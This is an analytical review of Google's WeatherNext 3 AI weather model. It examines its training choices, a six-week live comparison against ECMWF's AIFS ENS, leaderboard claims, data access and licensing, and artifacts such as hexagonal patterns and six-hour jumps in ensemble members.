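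A larger network does not guarantee a better forecast. Pfreundschuh and colleagues also compared versions with 280 million and 2.7 billion parameters, and the smaller one was more accurate at every lead time. They suspect that the larger one needed more training, and limited computing power had forced them to train it on shorter forecasts. Size and training therefore have to be tested together. Google increased the training computation along with the network's size, so this result does not show that the larger network in WeatherNext 3 failed to improve its forecasts.

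The extra years of ERA5 probably contributed little. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) compares a model trained on ERA5 from 1979 onward with one trained on ERA5 from 1993 onward, both of which were then trained further on data from 2016 to 2022. Their forecasts of the pressure pattern about 5.5 kilometers up were equally good in the northern hemisphere and differed only slightly in the southern. WeatherNext 3 also finishes its training on recent data, which may outweigh what it learned from the 1960s. But its developers added hourly starting times along with the early years, and the ECMWF test does not cover that change.

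Evidence on dropout is harder to apply to WeatherNext 3. *U-Cast* (2026) used dropout to create all the variety in its ensemble and got a better CRPS than with injected noise. But its model was trained to produce a suitable spread from the dropout masks, whereas WeatherNext 3's training cannot tune the spread that its masks add. U-Cast's results show that dropout can work in a weather ensemble, but not that Google's version makes up for having two networks instead of four.

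### An experiment that could settle the question

Google could retrain WeatherNext 3 with one change reversed at a time. One version would have no satellite images, another would use a network of the old size, a third would use ERA5 data only from 1979 onward, and a fourth would have no epistemic dropout. Everything else would stay the same, including the test year. Training two networks for each of the four versions would take roughly 20,000 chip-days, based on the compute used for the current model, although the smaller networks would need less.

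Withholding the images from the finished model would take less computation but could mislead, because that model has learned to rely on them. *HealDA* (2026) addresses this problem for an AI system that produces an analysis from observations. The system was trained further without satellite-derived winds and some other processed measurements so that it could adapt, and the paper describes the result as a more meaningful estimate of the data's value. Even then, forecasts lost the equivalent of about three to six hours of lead time.

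Gaps in the training record can distort such tests too. In *FuXiWeather2* (2026), removing several instruments that were often missing from the training data gave anomalous results, probably because the model had not learned to use them properly. When the researchers filled the gaps with simulated measurements, the same instruments seemed more important than they were, because the simulated data were unrealistically clean. WeatherNext 3 had no images for most of the starting times in its early training, so it may not use images as well as it could.

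The satellite test should also include a third version that receives images only up to the time of the analysis. For a run from 00 UTC, its newest image would be from 00 UTC instead of 05 UTC. If this version did as well as the full model, the images would be useful mainly because they contain details that ECMWF's analysis leaves out. If it did no better than the version without images, the images would be useful because they are newer than the analysis.

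All three versions need to be scored over the full 15 days, against humidity readings from weather balloons as well as the analysis. If the full model's advantage disappeared after two days, the 5% gain at longer lead times would have to come from something else. The humidity scores are only suggestive now, but they would become firm evidence if the advantage lasted and the balloon readings confirmed it.

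Researchers outside Google could test the benefit of satellite images on a smaller model. Google DeepMind's *PARDIG & SatWeave* (November 2026) announced the open release of its rain estimates and a multi-decade set of geostationary satellite mosaics. A model on a 1° grid would need far less computing power than WeatherNext 3 and could show whether the benefit of satellite images lasts beyond two days, but not how much they add at 0.1°.

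## Results in live operation

The scores for 2024 come from a test version of WeatherNext 3 and from older ECMWF analyses. To test the live version, Rasp and colleagues compared it with WeatherNext 2 and AIFS ENS, ECMWF's AI ensemble, from 1 July to 11 August 2026, using each system's operational data. They scored forecasts from 84 starting times, at 00 and 12 UTC each day, compared with 732 in 2024.

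The comparison starts on 1 July, the day after the live model's training data end, so the model was not trained on any of the weather it predicted. The model cannot have been ready that day, so Google probably produced at least the first forecasts some days late. This may be why the paper calls the comparison "quasi-real time".

### Six weeks against AIFS ENS

AIFS ENS is harder to beat than a physics-based ensemble. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that the center's AI system had errors 5 to 15% lower than its physics-based model for most variables in the medium range. For the comparison, Google used the second version of AIFS ENS, which followed in May 2026.

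| Forecast | Scored against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variables on pressure levels | ECMWF's analysis | WeatherNext 3 beat AIFS ENS on every variable, by about 10% on average in the first week |
| Surface variables | ECMWF's analysis | WeatherNext 3 beat AIFS ENS on most variables and lead times, after allowing for different grids |
| Temperature and humidity | Airports withheld from training | The station head had substantially smaller errors than AIFS ENS |
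| Wind at 10 meters | Airports withheld from training | WeatherNext 3 was 5% better than the other models |
| Rain | US radar | The PARDIG forecast was the most accurate |
| Rain | Rain gauges | The PARDIG and IMERG forecasts were about equal, and both were well ahead of AIFS ENS |

Ensemble size explains very little of the 10% margin. WeatherNext 3 has 64 members and AIFS ENS has 51, and the ordinary CRPS slightly favors larger ensembles. A well-calibrated ensemble of $M$ members has an expected score $1/M$ higher (worse), in relative terms, than an infinitely large one. That is 1.6% for 64 members and 2.0% for 51, a difference of 0.4 percentage points.

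WeatherNext 3's satellite images may explain more of the gap between it and AIFS ENS, at least in the first days, because AIFS ENS starts from ECMWF's analysis alone. The scores count lead time from initialization, so delivering forecasts sooner doesn't improve a system's score.

The live comparison covers only two of WeatherNext 3's 24 daily runs and none of the 20 short runs between analyses. Rasp and colleagues also could not compare hourly forecasts with those of AIFS, because a separate model that fills in the hours between AIFS steps had just come out and its forecasts were not yet readily available.

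### Two versions of one analysis

On pressure levels, Rasp and colleagues scored each model against its own version of ECMWF's analysis. Both versions come from the same original data. For WeatherNext 3, Google converts the data directly to a 0.25° grid. For AIFS ENS, the data are converted first to that model's coarser grid and then to 0.25°, which can smooth out small features.

Suppose the direct conversion gives 2 degrees in a mountain valley and the two-step conversion gives 2.6. AIFS ENS starts from 2.6 degrees, so scoring it against the direct version would add an error of 0.6 degrees at the start of the forecast. Using separate references avoids this, but it also means that the two models were not scored against exactly the same data. A smoother reference is usually easier to match, so this difference would tend to favor AIFS ENS.

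For surface variables, the main comparison scored both models against the HRES analysis at 0.1°. This put AIFS ENS at a disadvantage because its public forecasts are on a 0.25° grid and its starting values differ from that analysis. In the tests on 2024 data, scoring only the points that both grids share had removed part of WeatherNext 2's disadvantage. The same method made little difference for AIFS ENS, probably because its starting values differ from the analysis even at those points.

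Rasp and colleagues therefore also scored AIFS ENS against its own version of the analysis at 0.25°, and its CRPS fell substantially. WeatherNext 3 still did better on most surface variables and lead times, but not all. They did not run this check for sunlight, so the size of WeatherNext 3's lead there is uncertain.

Thermometer readings are a reference that favors neither version of the analysis. At the withheld airports, AIFS ENS was about as accurate as WeatherNext 2 for temperature and slightly worse for wind. The station head's temperature lead over AIFS ENS was therefore probably similar to its lead over WeatherNext 2. As in the tests on 2024 data, the competing forecasts were not fully corrected to station readings with statistical methods.

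### A short summer sample

Forty-two days contain fewer than three separate 15-day periods, so many of the 84 forecasts cover the same weather. Global averages on pressure levels are still fairly steady, because there are many weather systems around the world at any time. A 10% lead across every variable is unlikely to be due to chance. Rasp and colleagues warn against reading much into smaller differences, such as the 5% gain for wind speed, but that gain is more credible because it matches the result for early lead times in 2024.

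The rain scores are much noisier, especially those based on US radar. In July and August, much of the rain in the United States comes from thunderstorms, and a few stormy days can change the national average. The radar scores also include almost no snow. IMERG Final was not available for these weeks, so Google could not repeat the test in which WeatherNext 3 had shown its largest improvement. But the live rain results therefore do not depend on a record that the model was trained to reproduce.

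AIFS ENS predicted rain at the gauges more accurately than both WeatherNext 2 and ENS. Those were the only two models compared with WeatherNext 3 in the rain tests on 2024 data, so the percentages from those tests probably overstate its lead over the best rain forecasts now available from other developers.

A six-week summer sample cannot show how the models compare in a European winter storm or at the September peak of the Atlantic hurricane season. By early December 2026, more than five months had passed since the training data ended. Repeating the comparison over that whole period would almost quadruple the sample and add most of the northern autumn.

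### The upgrade that WeatherNext 2 missed

ECMWF upgraded its system in May, seven weeks before the comparison began. WeatherNext 3 and AIFS ENS had been trained on some data from the new system, but WeatherNext 2 had not. Its July forecasts therefore started from analyses that differed slightly from those in its training data.

WeatherNext 2's training data runs to the end of 2025 according to the paper's description of the competing models, but to the end of 2024 according to its account of the live results. Both dates are earlier than Google's first data from the new system, so the discrepancy does not affect the point about the upgrade. It does matter for judging how out of date WeatherNext 2 was, since an extra year of recent analyses could have improved its forecasts a little.

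It is unclear how much the upgrade hurt WeatherNext 2. ECMWF had expected the upgrade to substantially improve forecasts of dewpoint and cloud cover, which WeatherNext 2 does not predict. But changes to the physics or to the use of observations can also shift temperature, wind and humidity in the analysis. Google could measure the effect by training WeatherNext 2 on data up to 30 June 2026 and running it on the same six weeks.

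Without that experiment, the live results are better evidence of what a user gained by switching models in summer 2026 than of how much the new design improved forecasts. The 2024 tests are fairer to WeatherNext 2 in this respect, because both models were trained on data up to the same date.

### Brightband's ranking

Google calls WeatherNext 3 "the most advanced and accurate global weather model to date", citing live evaluations by Brightband, an AI weather startup. A ranking of forecast scores can support the claim about accuracy, but it does not measure how advanced a model is.

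Brightband runs *Operational WeatherBench*, a public leaderboard that scores live forecasts from AI and physics-based weather models every day, using standard metrics and an open toolkit. Gizmodo reported at the launch in September that WeatherNext 3 was already in first place, so Brightband must have scored forecasts from before the public announcement.

Neither the announcement nor Google's developer pages give the variables, reference data, lead times or number of days behind the ranking. They also omit the margin over the second-placed model and the rank of WeatherNext 2, so the claim does not show how much WeatherNext 3 improved on WeatherNext 2.

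These details can change what first place means. In Google's own comparison, the surface scores of AIFS ENS improved substantially when Rasp and colleagues changed the reference. WeatherNext 3's finer surface detail would count for little on a leaderboard with a 0.25° grid, while one based on thermometers could heavily favor the station head. A model with badly calibrated probabilities can still win a leaderboard that scores only the ensemble mean. First place in September is also weak evidence of first place in December, because the scores change daily and competitors release new versions.

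Brightband is a separate company from Google with its own products. In 2025, it said it was building a complete AI system for probabilistic forecasting, which makes it a potential competitor of Google. Brightband also has a two-year research agreement with NOAA to prepare a large archive of weather observations for training AI models.

Rasp and colleagues thank a Daniel Rothenberg in their acknowledgments, which hints at a connection between their paper and people who work on such benchmarks. *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2025) lists that name among the people involved in a set of test cases for extreme weather, and its slides mention that Brightband was considering an archive of AI models. Rasp and colleagues give neither an employer nor a reason for the thanks, so the acknowledgment does not establish that anyone at Brightband contributed to their paper.

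### Other measures of live skill

Several researchers and companies have argued that AI weather models need more testing under operational conditions. *RealBench* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that most benchmarks use reanalyses such as ERA5, which rely on delayed data assimilation. A model that starts from a reanalysis can therefore benefit from observations that would have arrived too late for a live forecast. Google's six-week comparison avoids this problem because all three AI systems used operational data.

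ForecastWatch, a company that has measured the accuracy of operational forecasts since 2003, now publishes a yearly ranking. Its founder, Floehr, argues in *Turning forecast verification into a public benchmark* that AI models are entering service faster than evidence of their operational skill appears. The first ranking covers June 2025 to May 2026, so it ends before WeatherNext 3 entered public use. If the next one follows the same schedule, it could include the model's first nine months of public use.

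Google and WindBorne each claim to have the most accurate model. WindBorne's *What's New in WeatherMesh-6* (June 2026) describes its AI model as the most skillful for medium-range forecasts. For July 2025 to March 2026, WindBorne reports errors up to 32% lower than those of ECMWF's AI ensemble and up to 38% lower than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Rasp and colleagues cite WeatherMesh-6 but did not include it in their live comparison.

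WindBorne's 32% cannot be compared directly with WeatherNext 3's lead of about 10% over AIFS ENS. The 32% is a maximum, while the 10% is an average over many variables. WindBorne measured the error of the ensemble mean, while Google used the CRPS. The two companies also tested on different months, and WindBorne's test ended before the second version of AIFS ENS came out. Only a comparison of both models on the same dates, against the same observations, could show which is more accurate.

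### The 2026 hurricane season

Tropical cyclones provide another outside test, but the preliminary 2026 figures are evidence about Google's earlier cyclone model, because they end on 6 September, three days after WeatherNext 3 launched. The figures are for GDMI, the US National Hurricane Center's adjusted version of Google's forecasts.

Scores for the whole season may not show how the two models differ either. If Google changed the model behind GDMI during the autumn, the season's average would mix forecasts from different models. A useful comparison would run both models on the same storms and check the spread of each ensemble. It would also count storms that only one model predicted, which Google's test on 2024 left out.

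Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) announced in August that the earlier cyclone model was becoming open source. Outside researchers could run it on the storms of autumn 2026 and compare its tracks and wind speeds with those from WeatherNext 3. They could then check both against the center's final reconstructions of the storms, once those are complete.

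### Access to the forecasts

Google uses WeatherNext 3 in its own products and supplies the forecasts to developers through the Google Maps Platform Weather API, which provides weather data to other apps and websites. People can view live forecasts and cyclone tracks on a map in Weather Lab, Google's interactive site for its experimental weather models.

Researchers and businesses can get the data through BigQuery, Earth Engine or Google Cloud Storage after asking Google to approve them for access. For WeatherNext 3, these services provide finished forecasts, not the model itself, so users do not need their own AI chips. Google's *WeatherNext, our most advanced AI for weather* also advertises open-source versions of research models and custom runs on Google's cloud, in which customers choose the ensemble size and forecast length. It does not specify which WeatherNext models each option includes.

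Google provides past WeatherNext 3 forecasts for 2026 and is adding forecasts for 2024 and 2025. Outsiders could use these to check Google's results against their own thermometers, rain gauges or wind turbines. They would first need to know which version of the model produced each forecast, because the live version was trained on weather data from 2024 and 2025. Google has versions whose training data end before 2024 and before 2025, and these would give a fair test.

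The license depends on the time that a forecast describes. Forecasts for the future and for the past hour fall under Google's terms for experimental real-time data. Forecasts for earlier times have a Creative Commons Attribution license (CC BY 4.0), which permits reuse, including commercial reuse, if the user credits the source. A forecast for noon on Saturday moves to the open license at 1 p.m. that day, even if Google issued it ten days earlier.

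Google describes WeatherNext 3 as an experimental system under active research and supplies its forecasts "as-is". It tells users never to rely on the model as their only source of information when life or property is at risk, and to follow official warnings from national weather services and local emergency authorities. In its launch announcement, Google names emergency responders tracking sudden wind shifts and air traffic controllers planning flight paths among the people the technology could help. Under Google's terms, they would have to use it alongside official forecasts. The warning is especially relevant to floods, because Google has not yet tested the model on extreme rain and leaves this to later work.

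## Faults in individual forecasts

The scores from 2024 and from live operation are averages over separate places and hours, so they measure how well WeatherNext 3 predicts, for example, the chance of rain in one town at 3 p.m. They don't measure whether the weather in a single ensemble member could really happen when followed across the map or through the day, and Rasp and colleagues show examples where it could not.

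### Right for each town, wrong for the river

As with WeatherNext 2, the training loss scores only marginal distributions, which are the forecasts for one variable at one place and time. It does not score the joint distribution, which also describes how values at different places and times vary together, so it does not directly penalize wrong relations between places.

Such errors matter when a risk depends on several places at once. Suppose two towns lie on streams that join farther down the valley. Each town has a 50% chance of 20 millimeters of rain, and the river floods only if both get it. In reality, the same storm always hits both towns or neither. The table compares three 64-member ensembles, using the ordinary CRPS:

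| Members | CRPS at each town | Forecast chance of a flood | CRPS for average rain over both towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 with both towns wet, 32 with both dry | 5 mm | 50% | 5 mm |
| 16 with both wet, 32 with one wet, 16 with both dry | 5 mm | 25% | 6.25 mm |
| 64 with exactly one town wet | 5 mm | 0% | 10 mm |

A resident of either town would find the three ensembles equally good, but only the first gives the right flood risk. The pooled score in the last column distinguishes the ensembles because it rates the average over an area instead of each point separately.

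In *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026) explain why a model with a good CRPS can still produce faulty individual forecasts. For a single number, only the true distribution gets the best expected score, but when developers average the scores of all the points on a map, a wrong distribution for the whole map can get the best expected score too. They add that models trained this way tend to produce too little fine detail, although the design behind WeatherNext 2 mostly avoided that fault.

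### Hexagons on the map

Individual ensemble members in WeatherNext 3 contain faint hexagonal patterns in most variables. The patterns come from the processor mesh, which is made of triangles. Nearly every mesh point has six neighbors, so the area closest to it is a hexagon about 120 kilometers across. The patterns are worst in the rain forecasts and in the temperature and dewpoint forecasts from the station head.

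Alet and colleagues had already found such patterns in WeatherNext 2's design, for example in humidity about 9 kilometers up on day 15. They noticed them mainly in variables with small weights in the training loss. Small weights cannot explain the patterns in WeatherNext 3's rain, because the PARDIG forecast has 15 times the weight of the rain forecast trained on analyses.

Google's *Use case and limitations for WeatherNext* calls the artifacts in WeatherNext 2 "subtle", but Google now describes "clear hexagonal patterns" in WeatherNext 3's PARDIG forecast. These patterns are stronger than in the IMERG forecast, and Rasp and colleagues attribute the difference to PARDIG's sharper distribution. That sharpness also gives the PARDIG forecast better scores overall, even though its maps are less realistic than the IMERG forecast's.

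The published example is a one-day forecast from 1 July 2026, with a color scale that stops at 1 millimeter an hour. Rasp and colleagues chose this low limit to make the hexagons easy to see. The hexagons would stand out less on an ordinary rain map.

Averaging the 64 members does not remove the hexagons, presumably because the mesh stays in the same place in every member. They are fainter in the median, but a median rain map can look clean because it leaves out all rain that fewer than half the members predict. For example, if 20 of the 64 members have rain at one point and 28 have rain at the next, the median is zero at both.

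### Jumps every six hours

WeatherNext 3 calculates hours 7 to 12 of a forecast in one step and hours 13 to 18 in the next. In a single member, the station head's temperature can jump between hours 12 and 13, and at every later boundary between steps. For example, if a member is 0.8 degrees too warm at hour 12 and 0.5 degrees too cold at hour 13, its temperature falls by 0.9 degrees while the real air warms by 0.4 degrees.

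The clock time of the jumps depends on the run. They come after 06, 12, 18 and 00 UTC in the 00 UTC run, and after 14, 20, 02 and 08 UTC in the 08 UTC run. A sudden change that moves with the forecast's start time is therefore probably an artifact rather than a front.

The network draws new random noise for each step, and the station head does not receive its own previous forecast. As a result, nothing directly ties the station head's temperature forecast for hour 13 to its forecast for hour 12. Each member also gets a new dropout mask when the noise changes, which could add to the jump between those hours, although Rasp and colleagues mention only the noise.

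The hourly forecasts trained on analyses, including temperature on the 0.1° grid, have no noticeable jumps. The network predicts them as changes from an earlier state, which probably keeps them continuous. The PARDIG and IMERG forecasts do jump, but less clearly. The network can use its previous rain forecasts as input, which may reduce the jumps.

The jumps matter most when forecasting how long conditions will last. Suppose a vineyard will either freeze at both hour 12 and hour 13 or stay above freezing at both, with equal chances. If each member's temperatures at the two hours were unrelated, the ensemble would still give the correct 50% chance of frost at each hour. But it would give a 25% chance of frost at both hours and a 75% chance of frost at one or more, when both should be 50%. The real error should be smaller, because each member's large-scale weather continues across the boundary.

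### Members that are too warm everywhere

Another fault of the station head is that individual members tend to be warmer or colder than the ensemble mean over the whole globe. This bias changes with the new noise at each six-hour step, which helps explain the jumps.

A shared bias can satisfy the training loss. The head has to spread its members at each station to cover local errors, and it can do this everywhere at once by shifting each member up or down across the whole world. But the real errors in Lyon and Sapporo are mostly unrelated. If 100 stations have unrelated errors of about 1 degree, the error of their average is about 0.1 degrees. If each member shifts all the stations together by about 1 degree, the ensemble's range for that average is ten times too wide.

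Rasp and colleagues do not give the size of the bias, so this is an upper limit for illustration. An electricity company that adds up heating demand across a continent could still get much too wide a range, because too many ensemble members would have every city unusually cold and too few would have a cold Madrid offsetting a mild Warsaw.

### What the developers repaired

Rain and cloud cover had a similar fault during development, with some members too wet or too cloudy overall. The developers reduced it by also scoring the global average. For a variable with weight $\lambda$, the loss becomes

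$$\lambda\left[\,\overline{\mathrm{CRPS}(x_1,x_2;y)}+0.3\,\mathrm{CRPS}(\bar{x}_1,\bar{x}_2;\bar{y})\right],$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two training forecasts, $y$ is the true map, and a bar means an average over the globe. Suppose the true global cloud cover is 65% and the two forecasts have 70% and 72%. The nearer forecast is 5 percentage points off, so the second term adds a penalty even if the scores at individual points are good.

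Local errors largely cancel in a global average, so the members should agree closely on it. The added term trains the network to keep their global averages close. Rasp and colleagues write that this effectively removes the bias for some variables. However, a member that is too wet over Europe and equally too dry over Asia still has the right global average.

The developers tried the same remedy on the station forecasts but dropped it because it made the patterns from the mesh worse. They accepted the biased members to avoid this more visible fault.

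Another repair deals with impossible values. In some forecasts, the values at a few fixed grid points became more unrealistic with each step. The cause was variables with natural limits, such as cloud cover. If the network predicts a cloud cover of 103%, it receives that value as input for the next step, although its training data contained nothing above 100%. Its next prediction may then be further off. Training covers at most eight steps in a row, while a 15-day forecast has 60, so an error that builds up slowly has little effect on the training loss.

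The developers now clip impossible values after every step, so that cloud cover stays between 0 and 100% and humidity, sunlight and rain do not fall below zero. This stopped the runaway points without retraining. Clipping cannot correct a value that is wrong but possible, such as a point that stays at 100% cloud for a week.

WeatherNext 3 is poor at forecasting how much sunlight would reach the ground under a cloudless sky. The developers did not fix this fault, and Google withholds the forecast. The poor skill is odd because the network receives the sunlight at the top of the atmosphere as an input and does not have to predict clouds for this variable.

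### Evidence that the members are mostly coherent

The pooled rain scores are the main evidence against a serious fault in how members combine the weather at different places. If the PARDIG forecast often put rain in the wrong combination of places, as the third ensemble in the table does, its lead over ENS should have shrunk as the areas grew. In tests on 2024 data, the lead did not shrink systematically.

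The test used IMERG as its reference, and WeatherNext 3's large lead there in forecasting drizzle could hide some weakness in the spatial pattern. Six-hour totals from the 00 and 12 UTC runs fit exactly within the model's steps, so they don't measure jumps between steps. The PARDIG forecast beat WeatherNext 2 and ENS at rain gauges on 24-hour totals, which do cross the boundaries between steps. There are no pooled scores for the station head, where the faults are clearest.

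Other tests check whether variables fit together. Relative humidity depends on both temperature and dewpoint, and the station head predicted it well at airports withheld from training. Alet and colleagues tested WeatherNext 2's design on wind speed, calculated from its two components, and the design beat GenCast by 4.8% on average. It beat GenCast by 7.8% on the difference between geopotential at about 9 and 5.5 kilometers, which is important for cyclone forecasts. The ensemble members also contain realistic cyclones, although in WeatherNext 3 the cyclones' strength varies too little between members.

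The station head's medians and other quantiles are largely free of jumps, even though its individual members jump. At each boundary, 64 new biases replace the 64 old ones, so individual members move up or down but the range they cover stays about the same. Antarctica is an exception because it has so few readings. The artificial stations that the developers added in training do not seem to have solved the problem there.

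ECMWF's AI ensemble also has artifacts. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* lists unphysical patterns under high ground, particularly after day 10. One example is in the day 15 temperature calculated for a level beneath the surface of the Andes.

### Training on more than single points

Several other models use losses that would penalize at least some of these faults. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) scores regional maps with 2.5-kilometer detail both at individual points and after splitting them into waves of different lengths. A false pattern that repeats every 120 kilometers would strengthen waves of about that length, so a loss of this kind might discourage hexagons. Kossaifi and colleagues also score the strength of waves, but not their position.

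For jumps in time, the closest alternative is *STIPP* (2026), a model that forecasts weather at stations in the French Alps. Its main version trains on the energy score, which extends the CRPS from single values to whole series:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\lVert x_i-y\rVert-\frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{i,j}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert .$$

Each $x_i$ is one member's full series of hourly values at a station, $y$ is the observed series, and the double bars denote the distance between two series. The score therefore depends on how one hour relates to the next. In WeatherNext 3, the score would have to cover at least two six-hour steps, since a score within one step would miss the boundary between steps.

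### Choosing an output

The faults affect WeatherNext 3's outputs differently:

| Output | Hexagons in single members | Six-hour jumps | Global bias of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly variables trained on analyses | Faint in most | Not noticeable | Reduced by the added loss for rain and cloud |
| IMERG rain | Visible | Some | Reduced by the added loss |
| PARDIG rain | Strong | Some | Reduced by the added loss |
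| Station temperature and dewpoint | Strong | Clear | Present |

Most of these problems don't affect probabilities for one place and hour. A user can look up the chance of frost in Lyon at 6 a.m., or the median temperature there, without following any single ensemble member. The percentiles Google publishes suit this use.

Hourly percentiles cannot be added to get the percentile of a total, however. Suppose a shower is certain to drop 5 millimeters in one of six hours, and each hour is equally likely. Every hour has a 17% chance of rain, so its 90th percentile is 5 millimeters. Adding the six percentiles gives 30 millimeters, six times the rain that will fall. Only the individual ensemble members give the right total, so users who need totals have to rely on them and are the most exposed to their faults.

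The pooled scores support using the members for rain totals over an area. Following a station-head member through time, for example to estimate how long a frost will last or how fast a city will cool, requires more care. The 0.1° temperatures are smoother in time than the station head's but less accurate at thermometers.

A standard technique called ensemble copula coupling could combine the station-head temperatures with the smoother 0.1° forecast. At each hour and place, the user would sort the 64 station-head temperatures and assign the warmest to the member with the warmest 0.1° temperature, the second warmest to the member with the second warmest, and so on. This keeps the station head's percentiles but takes the order of the members from the 0.1° forecast. Rasp and colleagues do not report trying it.

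Google suggests using WeatherNext forecasts as input for flood models and regional weather models, which often need complete ensemble members. It lists the hexagons, the jumps and the global bias as limitations, as well as errors inherited from analyses and rain data. It also lists blurring, but mainly for older single-forecast models, because ensemble members keep sharper structures. Some of the sharpness in WeatherNext 3's members, however, comes from the outline of the mesh showing in the forecast.

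Google also warns that the live model's accuracy may differ from the research model's. Anyone who publishes findings from the archived forecasts has to include a notice that the data are "not intended, validated, or approved for real world use".
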